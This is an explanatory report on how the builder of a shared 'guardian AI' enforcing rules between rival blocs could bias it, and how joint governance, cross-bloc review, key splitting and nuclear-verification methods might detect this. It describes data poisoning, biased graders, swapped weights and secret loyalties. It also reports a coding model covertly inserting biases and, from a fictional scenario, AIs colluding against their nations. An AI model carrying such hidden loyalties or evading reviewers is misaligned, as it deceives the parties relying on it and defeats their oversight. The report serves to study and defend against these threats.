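# Verifiable training records and joint development of a shared guardian AI

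## What is a shared guardian AI, and how could its builders bias it?

A guardian AI is an AI system that interprets and enforces the rules between parties that have entrusted it with this role but do not fully trust one another. The parties could be states, alliances of states or companies. The guardian is shared if all of them rely on its rulings and none of them owns it. No such system exists. The idea comes from writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Whoever builds the guardian can bias it before the other parties see it at work.

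### Why rivals might want one

Forethought's report *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) describes how groups with serious disagreements, if they are willing to compromise, could jointly design AI systems that embody the compromise and give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. The report presents this as a possible solution to commitment problems, one of three reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why rational parties might fight. In a commitment problem, two sides can see a deal that both prefer to war, but they cannot secure it because one of them will later gain by breaking it and a promise made now will not prevent that. A guardian with its own means of enforcement would help more than a treaty alone, which does not help much when its only enforcers are the states that might break it.

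Rules also have gaps that someone must fill. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing an AI system as a judge and starting a fresh copy for each unclear case, so that later experience cannot have shifted its values. Error correction and redundant copies could keep the stored judge unchanged for a very long time, which will appeal to parties who fear drift. But error correction would also preserve any bias, and a biased guardian would never retire as human judges do. A guardian needs both reliable storage and stable, intended goals. The three call the argument for preserving information solid, and the argument that AI systems can be given such goals somewhat less certain.

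Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author presents as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, discusses the builder's position. If developers can get an AI system to follow a chosen set of principles, the first project to build AGI has to choose them, in the form of a constitution or model specification. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say when the text is unclear or somebody wants to change it. By default, then, the project controls how its systems behave, and how the systems that they build behave. This point about control holds even if AI progress is not very fast and very concentrated, though the note's larger conclusion, that such a project might turn into a de facto world government, depends on both conditions.

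Outsiders who expected that outcome might steal the system's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch strikes. So the builders would also benefit from giving outsiders assurances they can check. Forethought's preferred remedy is a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, which would change who sits on the board but would not by itself show the board what the engineers did.

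### Three blocs and a non-aggression rule

Suppose that three blocs of states, A, B and C, agree on a rule that no community in any bloc may attack another community or prepare to. They commission a guardian AI that reads the evidence in each dispute and decides whether a community has broken the rule. If it finds that one has, all three blocs impose sanctions. Bloc A builds the guardian because it has the engineers.

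A wants the guardian to favour it in close cases, since everyone would notice if the guardian overlooked an invasion. For example, when a community in A moves armed drones up to a border and calls this an exercise, the guardian treats it as one, but when a community in B does the same, the guardian treats it as preparation for an attack. This is capture, in which the builders make the system favour them, openly or secretly, contrary to what the parties agreed.

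B and C could learn little from the verdicts alone about whether the guardian is biased. Suppose ten close cases between A and B come up in a decade, and a fair guardian is equally likely to decide each for A or B. A captured guardian decides eight of them for A. A fair one would decide at least eight for A in 56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or about 5% of the time, so B could suspect bias but A could still attribute the verdicts to chance.

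A deliberate bias in how the guardian decides close cases is worse than its size suggests, because A knows where the bias lies. A can keep its conduct where the guardian is lenient and go a little further each year, protected by an institution that B has agreed to obey. Honest errors seem less worrying because they affect everyone. For those, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman seem right that a system built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction might not have to treat every edge case exactly as its creators would have, so long as it stops all the egregious uses and rarely interferes with normal life.

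### How a model comes about

The guardian would presumably be a descendant of today's large language models. Such a model consists of a program, which is fairly short, and a very large collection of numbers, the weights, which fix how the finished model behaves. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developers gather an enormous body of text, cut it into small pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the predictions better:

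$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L$ measures how poor the predictions were (the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next). The developers repeat this step many times. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it hasn't been trained for a particular task.

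Post-training shapes how the model behaves. The developers write a specification, which states how the system should behave and whose interests it must weigh. They produce example answers that fit the specification and set up graders, which may be people, other models or fixed tests, to score the model's answers. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. During this process, the developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. At deployment, they load the final weights onto servers, usually along with written instructions and other software.

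The training recipe is everything the developers declare as going into this process: the data, code, settings, graders, and random seeds that fix the order of the data and the starting numbers. The training record is the evidence they keep of the process, such as saved checkpoints and signed logs.

No one in this process writes the system's objectives in a form that the machine executes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions that determine what the system does, whereas frontier AI systems learn their behaviour from training on massive datasets. An engineer from bloc B who read the guardian's program line by line would find instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers, and these would be the same whether the guardian was fair or biased. The difference would be in the billions of weights, none of which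 individually means "favour A".

The blocs could, and probably should, give the guardian the agreed rule as a written instruction every time it hears a case. But the weights would still determine how the model interprets the instruction, including what it counts as "preparing an attack".

### Where bloc A could act

A could start by biasing the text, for example with a clause that exempts "defensive measures customary in the region". The clause sounds neutral, but if only A's communities have a long habit of border exercises, it would in practice exempt only A's exercises. This is the most visible way to cheat, since B and C can read the clause and argue about it, though they have to foresee how it will apply in cases that nobody has yet imagined.

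A's engineers could hide a bias more easily in the data and the graders. They would choose thousands of example disputes for post-training, and without including a single false one, they could choose them so that troop movements of the kind A favours usually turn out to be exercises. Or they could build a grader that scores a ruling slightly higher when it goes A's way. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned examples can systematically bias a model's outputs while leaving no obvious trace in the finished system. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A backdoor is cruder than a bias in close judgements, so 250 is not an estimate of how many examples it would take to bias a guardian, but it gives an idea of how little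 material B's auditors might have to find in a very large dataset.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used those repositories in training its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny acted alone and had no access to the company, whereas Bloc A's engineers would have full access.

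A could also publish a fair recipe and depart from it during the training run, for example, by training for an extra day on a file that the recipe does not list or by restarting from a doctored checkpoint. Even if A follows the recipe, it can train a fair guardian, let B and C examine it for as long as they like, and then load different weights onto the servers used to decide cases.

### Secret loyalty, open bias and accident

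The form of capture that should worry B and C most is secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. According to the paper, proof-of-concept versions exist in open-weight models and already evade some audits.

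Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which secret loyalties vary. The first is how broadly the loyalty activates. A narrow loyalty activates on a trigger that the attacker has defined, while with a broad one the model continuously assesses whether the context calls for it. The second is how freely the model acts once the loyalty is active, from taking a single pre-specified action to doing whatever it judges most useful to the principal.

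In the example, a guardian that finds "no breach" whenever a submission contains a certain odd phrase is at the narrow end of both. A guardian that looks for a way to help A in every dispute, and chooses between discounting a witness, delaying a ruling and asking B for more evidence, is at the broad end of both. A wants a loyalty somewhere in between, one that becomes active in any close case involving A but only tips the verdict.

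If the bias is open, for example because the specification states that A's security interests take precedence, B and C can refuse to sign. Kwon and colleagues accept that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. They argue for technical work on secret loyalties because these are meant to escape those checks.

Accidental misalignment differs from a secret loyalty in that training can leave a system with aims that nobody intended, and these need not favour anyone in particular. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so inspectors can start by asking whether the model treats a given actor as special. An AI system could in general have many possible secret principals, but for this guardian the first one to check is A.

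Definitions of secret loyalty differ on whether it must be deliberate. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's own views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Kwon and colleagues mention the behaviour as a precedent, and it fits a definition based only on what the model does and who knows about it. Forethought's summary of the same paper adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which would exclude Grok 4 if xAI's account is true. This report uses "secret loyalty" only for deliberate cases, because whoever creates one deliberately will work to hide it. An accidental bias would harm B just as much. For example, the guardian might favour A if the training data contained more of A's legal writing than of anyone else's, even if every engineer was honest.

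The worry about secret loyalties draws heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove that check. The paper describes three ways a very small group could seize a state. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to them. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that, for instance, military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. The second route applies almost unchanged to a guardian, and it would be easier for A because its rivals would hand over the powers of enforcement themselves.

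### What bloc A would have to show

In work on verification, the prover is the party that claims to have trained a model in a certain way, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Here A is the prover, and B and C are the verifiers. If B supplied part of the data, B would be the prover for that part. A's assurance that the guardian is fair consists of five claims.

1. The specification is what the parties agreed. B and C need to know that the text used in training is the one they signed, and that they understood what its clauses would do to them in a border dispute.
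2. The recipe carries it out. The example disputes and the graders must teach the agreed rule, and not a version of it in which A's drone movements are usually innocent.
3. The run followed the recipe and nothing else. No unlisted file of rulings went in, and no doctored checkpoint took the place of an honest one.
4. The weights in use came from that run. The guardian that hears the case is the one that B and C examined.
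5. The system pursues what the specification says. Faced with a real dispute, and with A's interests at stake, it applies the rule.

If one of the claims is false, the guardian may still be fair, since A might have added an unlisted file that turns out to have no effect. But B and C lose their reason for confidence, because each of the middle claims only passes along what the one before it established. Perfect evidence about the run doesn't help them if the recipe was biased, nor does a perfect recipe if other weights are on the servers. If B were 95% sure of each claim, given that the ones before it held, it could be only about 77% sure of all five. B should be even less confident than that, because A will cheat wherever B's checks are weakest instead of spreading its efforts evenly.

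If B could reliably read the deployed system's objectives from its weights, it could check the fifth claim by comparing them with the agreed text, and would hardly need the second, third and fourth claims. Those three matter because nobody can yet do this, so B has to use the history of the weights as indirect evidence of what they contain. The fifth claim can be false even when the other four are true and nobody has cheated, because an honest run of an honest recipe can produce a system that learned something other than what its makers meant to teach.

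## What would joint governance and joint staffing let each party check?

B and C would have to take less on trust if A did not build the guardian alone. Several authors have designed joint AI projects, mostly for AGI in general rather than for a guardian, and most of these designs give the other states some say over the project. But a state can't see what the engineers do just by having a seat on the board. It would need its own engineers inside the project.

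### Four designs

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and its allies set up the original Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. In MacAskill's version, nine founding states invest in a project, agree to ban frontier training outside it, and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The founders are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

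In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an institution that would develop advanced AI itself and be the only body in the world allowed to do so. Its member states would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computation.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and sorts them into five concepts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a modest version that would do only safety research and would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a larger European body controlled by member countries, with two independent expert boards to advise them.

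Open global investment is the most commercial design. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more corporations, encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares, and having the host government set the rules.

| Design | Who governs | Who does the engineering | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, with votes in proportion to equity | Contracted companies | The founders, in encrypted parts |
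| MAGIC | Signatory states under a treaty, with no voting rule specified | Scientists whom the consortium selects and vets | The consortium, in an isolated facility |
| CERN for AI | Usually member states | Visiting researchers or a new laboratory, depending on the version | Existing developers in a safety-only version, the new laboratory in a larger one |
| Open global investment | Shareholders and the host government | The company's staff | The company |

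B would learn very little about a guardian from owning shares in the AI company. Bostrom's main concern is expropriation, and he argues that powerful people in many countries would have a reason to defend the company's property rights if they owned part of it. He sketches share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests that a single foreign country might hold up to 20%. B could use such a stake to help elect directors, but the company would not have to show B its graders. This isn't much of a criticism of the model as a way to run an AI company, because Bostrom offers it as something that could exist soon and that governments could supplement with further agreements.

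### MacAskill's voting rule

Most decisions in the Intelsat for AGI need a simple majority of votes, which are allocated by equity. The US gets 52%, so it can make these decisions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These include decisions on the alignment target (the fundamental parts of the specification), deployment and any release of the weights.

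The other eight founders together hold 15% of the equity. If only founders vote, the US has 52/67 of the votes, or about 78%, and passes the first test alone. It needs five other founders to pass the second, so any four of the eight can block a target, even though four average ones would hold only 7.5% of the equity. The eight can't impose a target, because together they have only 22% of the votes.

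The result changes when other countries vote. Non-founders can buy up to 23% of the equity, but companies that buy shares get no votes. A further 10% goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models on their own. It isn't clear whether this 10% carries votes, so the table gives both cases. It assumes the eight smaller founders hold equal shares.

| Who votes | US share | What the US still needs for a major decision |
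|---|---|---|
| Founders only (67 points of equity) | 77.6% | Any five other founders |
| Founders, and countries that have bought the whole 23% (90 points) | 57.8% | Any five other founders, whose equity just covers the 8 points it lacks |
| Everyone, including the reserved 10% (100 points) | 52% | All eight other founders, or five of them and about 5.3 points from elsewhere |

The US loses its two-thirds majority as soon as other countries cast more than 11 points, because its 52 points are two thirds of 78. But the non-founders cannot block a decision even if they vote all their equity, because they have 33 points out of 100, just short of the third they would need.

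This is a problem for a guardian, because the states that most need assurance would probably be outside the founding group. MacAskill encourages China to join, but only as a non-founding member, presuming that the US would not accept it as a founder. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it could not block an alignment target that the founders wanted. A guardian for three rival blocs would need a rule that lets each bloc veto the target.

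MacAskill's draft of the treaty is weaker than his summary of the plan. It requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions and leaves out the founders' test, so if only founders voted, the US could set the constraints on the target by itself. As an example of what those constraints should achieve, the draft says the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. B should want that clause, but under this text B would depend on the US to keep it.

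Intelsat is a precedent for this kind of voting. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The first satellite flew within about a year of the agreement.

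Intelsat's members accepted those terms partly because the US had promised to renegotiate them, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. MacAskill copies this too, proposing an interim treaty that lasts until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. Accepting worse terms at first was reasonable for Intelsat's members because they could launch different satellites later. But it would be a bad trade for B if A trained the guardian during the interim period, because the guardian might already be enforcing A's version of the rule by the time B got its better voting share.

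### Splitting the weights

MacAskill also wants to prevent the US from taking the finished system. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that two thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for this, in its footnotes.

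The simplest way to apply it is to encrypt the weights with a single key, which is just a large number $s$, and to split the key. For six of nine founders, a computer picks five random numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$ and forms

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5 \pmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by $p$. The first founder receives $f(1)$, the second $f(2)$, and so on up to $f(9)$. The computer then erases $s$ and the random numbers. Six points determine a curve of this kind, so any six founders can put their values together, reconstruct $f$ and read off $s = f(0)$. With only five points, every possible value of $s$ fits some curve equally well. Five founders who pool their shares therefore learn nothing about the key.

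Equity plays no part here. The US has one share out of nine, and six of the others could open the weights without it.

However, the method protects the weights only while they are stored. The chips need them in usable form whenever the guardian decides a case or continues training, and half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. Whoever controls a machine while it holds the decrypted weights may be able to copy them. The contractor also has the weights before anyone else, since it trains the model. The founders would have to trust that it kept no copy and that the file it encrypted was the model they had examined. Joint encryption by nine governments also would not remove any bias already in the model.

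The kill switches are for the case in which the US seizes the data centres once AGI exists. Leaders of every founding state would have access to them. MacAskill thinks the US might plausibly not accept this, and passes on a milder variant from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Either version works best against a breach that everyone can see, such as soldiers arriving at a data centre. If the guardian leaned slightly towards A in close cases, B would not know about it and so would have no reason to use the switch.

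MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that a feedback loop of AI improving AI software will be relatively weak, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for so much effort, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

### The board votes and a company trains

Suppose blocs A, B and C agree to give each other a veto over the alignment target, and they agree on the non-aggression rule word for word. A company in A's territory then trains the guardian.

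The vote gives B and C good evidence for half of the first claim, that the specification is the text they agreed. But if the veto covers only the fundamental parts, a clause that exempts "defensive measures customary in the region" could pass as a detail. The vote gives them almost no evidence for the second and third claims, that the recipe carries out the specification and that the run followed the recipe. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes which company gets the contract and when to deploy a model, but not which example disputes go into post-training or how a grader scores them. Those would be ordinary decisions, which the US can win alone, though more likely an engineer would make them and the board would never hear of them.

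B and C do have one strong source of bargaining power. Deployment needs their consent, so they can refuse to switch the guardian on until the company shows them evidence. But somebody still has to produce that evidence, and somebody on B's side has to be able to judge it.

An internal auditor could do some of this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and detailed plans for emergencies, including a power grab by insiders. If B and C appointed these auditors, they would have their own observers on site. But auditors mostly examine what the engineers have recorded, and engineers who choose 5,000 true example disputes from a pool of 50,000 may not record why they chose those.

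MAGIC would employ the scientists itself and select them partly for international representation, but its security rules would remove much of the benefit. Scientists would work in compartments, so a researcher from B might spend years on one component without seeing the graders that A's researchers wrote. Hausenloy and colleagues also want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries. They expect many states to join the ban on outside development but few to take part in the most advanced research. These restrictions may well be the right way to keep dangerous technology from spreading, but they would leave most members unable to check the guardian they had signed up to.

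### Joint money: Canada, Germany and LawZero

Canada and Germany have already begun to fund AI development together. In February 2026 they signed a joint declaration that listed the work of LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a possible area of future cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would give it up to C$300 million.

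The money is for "Scientist AI", which LawZero wants to reason transparently and answer from evidence, without goals of its own. LawZero also expects it to serve as a guardrail for other developers' models. If it worked, it would be relevant to a guardian, because judging requires weighing evidence but doesn't require having goals. So far this is only an aim, and even a system without goals could misread A's drone movements if its training data were biased in A's favor.

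Canada and Germany are funding the project jointly, with C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero will also open an office in Berlin. But the engineering stays with LawZero alone, and it will set up the new computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian partners, Hypertec and 5C. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". His German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of "our technological sovereignty".

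BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero has said it is a non-profit to insulate it from market and government pressures. This insulation is close to the opposite of joint control, though it is sensible for a research institute and may be all that two allies need. If Germany came to distrust the system, having paid for half of it would not by itself let German engineers inspect the training.

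### Two signatures from different blocs

Joint governance and joint staffing are separate choices. A project could give every bloc a veto but employ only A's engineers, or let A control the board but employ engineers from every bloc. B might well learn more about the guardian under the second arrangement.

Joint staffing would rest on two-person approval, which many software companies already use for important code. An engineer who wants to change the code proposes the change, and a colleague has to read and approve it before it enters the shared version. For a guardian, the colleague would come from another bloc, and the rule would cover data as well as code. It might work like this:

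1. An engineer from A proposes a change, such as a new batch of 500 example disputes.
2. A lottery picks the reviewer from among the engineers of B and C, so that A cannot choose a friendly one.
3. The reviewer reads the batch, asks questions, and signs it with a private cryptographic key or refuses.
4. The training machines accept only files that carry both signatures.
5. The same rule applies when someone restarts training from a checkpoint or loads weights onto the servers that decide cases.

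The fourth step matters most. If only A's engineers administer the machines, they can switch off the signature check, and the rule then constrains only the honest engineers. Access to the machines would therefore also have to require two people.

With three rival blocs, each would have to sign the graders, the example disputes and the final weights. If two signatures were enough, A and B could approve a bias against C. Joint staffing would also let B's engineers plant a bias of their own, which they could not do if A built the guardian alone.

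Such a system would be quite good at catching departures from the recipe. An extra day of training on an unlisted file, or a restart from a doctored checkpoint, would need a signature that B's engineer has no reason to give. This signature requirement supports the third claim, and the rule about loading weights supports the fourth.

The second claim is harder to check. A reviewer can catch a grader that gives extra points to A by name, for example by swapping the communities' names in each dispute and seeing whether the score changes. But swapping names won't reveal a bias towards a habit that only A's forces have, like the bias in the clause about customary defensive measures. A good programmer would probably miss that bias, but someone from B who knows how A's army behaves might notice it.

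Mixed teams help with this, because a reviewer who sees only finished changes doesn't know what the alternatives were. An engineer from B who works in the grader team every day hears why the team rejected an earlier version, and can ask why every borderline drone case seems to come out the same way. Rotating people between teams every few months also helps a little, because each newcomer reads a predecessor's work, and a group with a secret has to either hide it from the newcomer or recruit them.

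### How much would the reviewers miss?

The obvious objections are that B's engineers may be worse than A's and that A may bribe some of them. A small calculation suggests which matters more. Suppose a bias needs $k$ separate changes, a fraction $c$ of the reviewers secretly work for A, and an honest reviewer notices what is wrong with a given change with probability $d$. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the whole bias gets through is

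$$\left(c + (1-c)(1-d)\right)^k$$

Suppose a bias needs three changes to pass review, one reviewer in ten is corrupt, and honest reviewers notice a biased change 30% of the time. The bias gets through in about 39% of attempts. Removing every corrupt reviewer lowers this only to 34%, while training the honest reviewers to notice 90% of biased changes lowers it to about 0.7%, even if the corrupt ones stay. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers from the same bloc would tend to miss the same things. Still, B should probably put improving expertise ahead of preventing bribery, at least as long as the lottery keeps A from sending its changes to reviewers it has bribed.

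B and C can hire experts from third countries, and they can pay A's engineers to teach theirs. They can also insist that reviewers reject any change they don't understand, so A has to write changes that others can follow. None of this helps if only A's leading company has the relevant skill. B's engineers would then be signing changes on trust, and their signatures would make the guardian look better checked than it was.

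Security is a more difficult objection because the blocs' interests really do conflict here. According to MacAskill, one disadvantage of an international project is that involving more actors could make information harder to secure. Hausenloy and colleagues write that inclusion may pose "a direct tradeoff with security". Suppose that each insider has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing something vital in a given year. Doubling the number of insiders from 200 to 400 would then raise the chance of at least one theft in a year from about 18% to about 33%.

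Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had some 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large secret projects can work. They say the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946. The military did keep it from the public, but the Soviet Union found out, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed on details of the bomb. His case illustrates a risk of staffing a secret project from several countries, even friendly ones.

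B's reviewers can check the guardian's training without taking a copy of its weights. They need to read example disputes, graders and training code, which they could do on machines inside the site that display files but do not export them. A threshold key also makes it harder for any one reviewer to take the weights. A discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* makes a similar suggestion. The original Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members, but an AGI project could share only some of it and give the founders only encrypted chunks of the weights.

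This does not remove the conflict. The training code may itself be A's most valuable secret, since a bloc that learned A's methods could train a rival system without stealing any weights. A would then want to hide the files that B most needs to read. The blocs could avoid some of this by training the guardian with older methods that all of them already know, but the guardian would be less capable. That may be acceptable for a system whose job is to read evidence and apply a fairly short rule.

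Reviews also take time, and MacAskill worries that a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors. His plan and MAGIC both forbid frontier training outside the project. If the ban holds, the project has no competitors, and a delay of some months does little harm compared with decades of biased rulings. If it doesn't hold, A will say that the reviewers are losing the race for everyone, and they'll come under pressure to sign faster.

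### When AI systems write the code

Two-person approval works only if both people can read what they approve. Anthropic, which MacAskill names as a possible contractor, reported in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is self-reported and covers Anthropic's ordinary work, but a guardian project would probably be similar. Human reviewers would face far more code than they could read closely, and they could not question the model about it as they would a colleague. If A supplied the coding model and had given it a secret loyalty, the model could add small biases to graders and data filters without any of A's engineers on the project knowing, so rotation and mixed teams would not catch it.

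The blocs could limit the damage by keeping the most sensitive parts small. A grader's instructions and the script that selects the example disputes might run to a few thousand lines, and people from each bloc could read all of them. B and C could also use their own models to review the rest. This helps only if those models are good enough to find what A's model has hidden and were developed independently of it. If B had trained its model on the outputs of A's model, for example, both might miss the same problems.

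*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an extreme case of this. In one of its endings, the US and China each have a superhuman AI system that humans can no longer check. The two systems help negotiate a peace treaty. Its central provision is that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and serve the interests of both nations. New tamper-evident chips will run only Consensus-1. People celebrate the treaty, but neither AI system was loyal to its own country, and Consensus-1 carries out a bargain the two made to divide the future between themselves.

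Although a story is not evidence that this would happen, it shows that joint design by AI systems depends on B's AI working for B. If it does, B has a capable reviewer that can argue with A's AI over every grader. Otherwise, adding AI reviewers adds parties with interests of their own, and the humans on both sides may see only that the reviewers agree. B would have to establish that its own AI is loyal before the joint project began, which involves the same five claims, with B's own engineers as the prover.

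## What do earlier devices built for parties that distrust each other show?

Arms controllers have faced a version of bloc B's problem since around 1990. A state that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead can't let foreign inspectors examine it, because they would learn how to build one. The inspectors won't believe that a sealed container holds a warhead just because the state says so. Both sides therefore want an instrument that measures the radiation from the container but shows only a yes or a no. Arms controllers call this an information barrier.

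*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two tests for the instruments used in nuclear inspections. Certification satisfies the host that the instrument doesn't leak secrets. Authentication satisfies the inspector that the host hasn't rigged it, so the answer comes from a true measurement and the device has no hidden switch. Satisfying one party makes it harder to satisfy the other. The Los Alamos paper *Random selection as a confidence building tool* explains that the host can protect its secrets by measuring in its own facility with instruments it controls, but the inspector then has little reason to believe the output.

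In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian inspectors a green light as confirmation that weapon components were real. One inspector remarked that this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

### Boxes with a red and a green light

The US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002, to work out how the agency could monitor material from dismantled weapons. Thomas Shea headed the IAEA's office for it. The parties considered every possible method of measurement, writes Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They chose to compare the measurements with unclassified reference values behind a barrier.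 Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions the instrument had to answer:

1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Does its mass exceed a threshold set for the facility?

Measuring gamma rays is enough to answer the first two questions, because each isotope emits them at characteristic energies. According to Shea's later account, *The Trilateral Initiative*, plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. A neutron count, combined with the gamma readings, gives the mass. The prototype was a large box that flashed green for yes and red for no, and a security system disabled it if anyone opened it.

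Certification went fairly well. American and Russian laboratories kept working on the prototype after 2002 and by 2010 had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. Authentication made less progress. The host country had to manufacture the instrument, and in 2001 Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task. Having the IAEA supply the instrument would only have shifted the problem to the host country. Mayhew notes that the US or Russia would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or sending it back. All three parties agreed that they should design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they had done so.

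The plan included plutonium samples, some of which should pass and some fail. These would expose a box that always showed green, but not a box with a switch that the host flips after the test. B would have the same problem if it tested the guardian on practice disputes and A had trained the guardian to recognise them.

Britain and Norway began their own project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype. In a June 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspectors, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. According to the two governments' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the inspectors used the barrier four times and got the right answer each time. However, authentication of the equipment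 was only simulated.

They also ran into what they called the initialization problem. The barrier could confirm that an object had properties that a warhead would have, but not that it was the declared warhead, and documents about the object's history helped only a little. The Trilateral Initiative had avoided this problem by deciding not to establish whether the items were warheads. B can't avoid it, because the fifth claim is about what the guardian is, and fair rulings in every test would show only that it has properties that a fair guardian would have.

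The second British-Norwegian device measured real plutonium, first at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and then, with an improved analysis, against standard samples in 2014. To learn which was easier to authenticate, the team wrote the device's software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. Even so, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in practice.

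The same paper warns that people who work together for a long time may mistake their trust in each other for confidence in the process. Joint staffing carries this risk too, because B's engineers may come to like A's, and that friendship would not be evidence that the graders are sound.

### One unit in ten, or ten in ten

Random selection lets inspectors examine how a device is built without seeing the secrets it measures. The host delivers ten supposedly identical units. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. Those nine have never been near a warhead, so dismantling them reveals no secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) adds a joint test of the selected unit before the parties use it.

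If the host rigs one unit, the lottery has a one in ten chance of picking it. Otherwise the rigged unit is among the nine on the workbench. Inspectors who can recognise the trick will catch the host nine times out of ten, which should deter most governments.

If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors are certain to use a rigged unit and certain to have nine more in front of them. Everything now depends on the chance $d$ that they recognise the trick when they see it. The nine units don't give them nine independent chances, because whatever fooled them in the first will probably fool them in the rest. The host then succeeds with a probability of about

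$$P(\text{all ten rigged}) = 1 - d, \qquad P(\text{one rigged}) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

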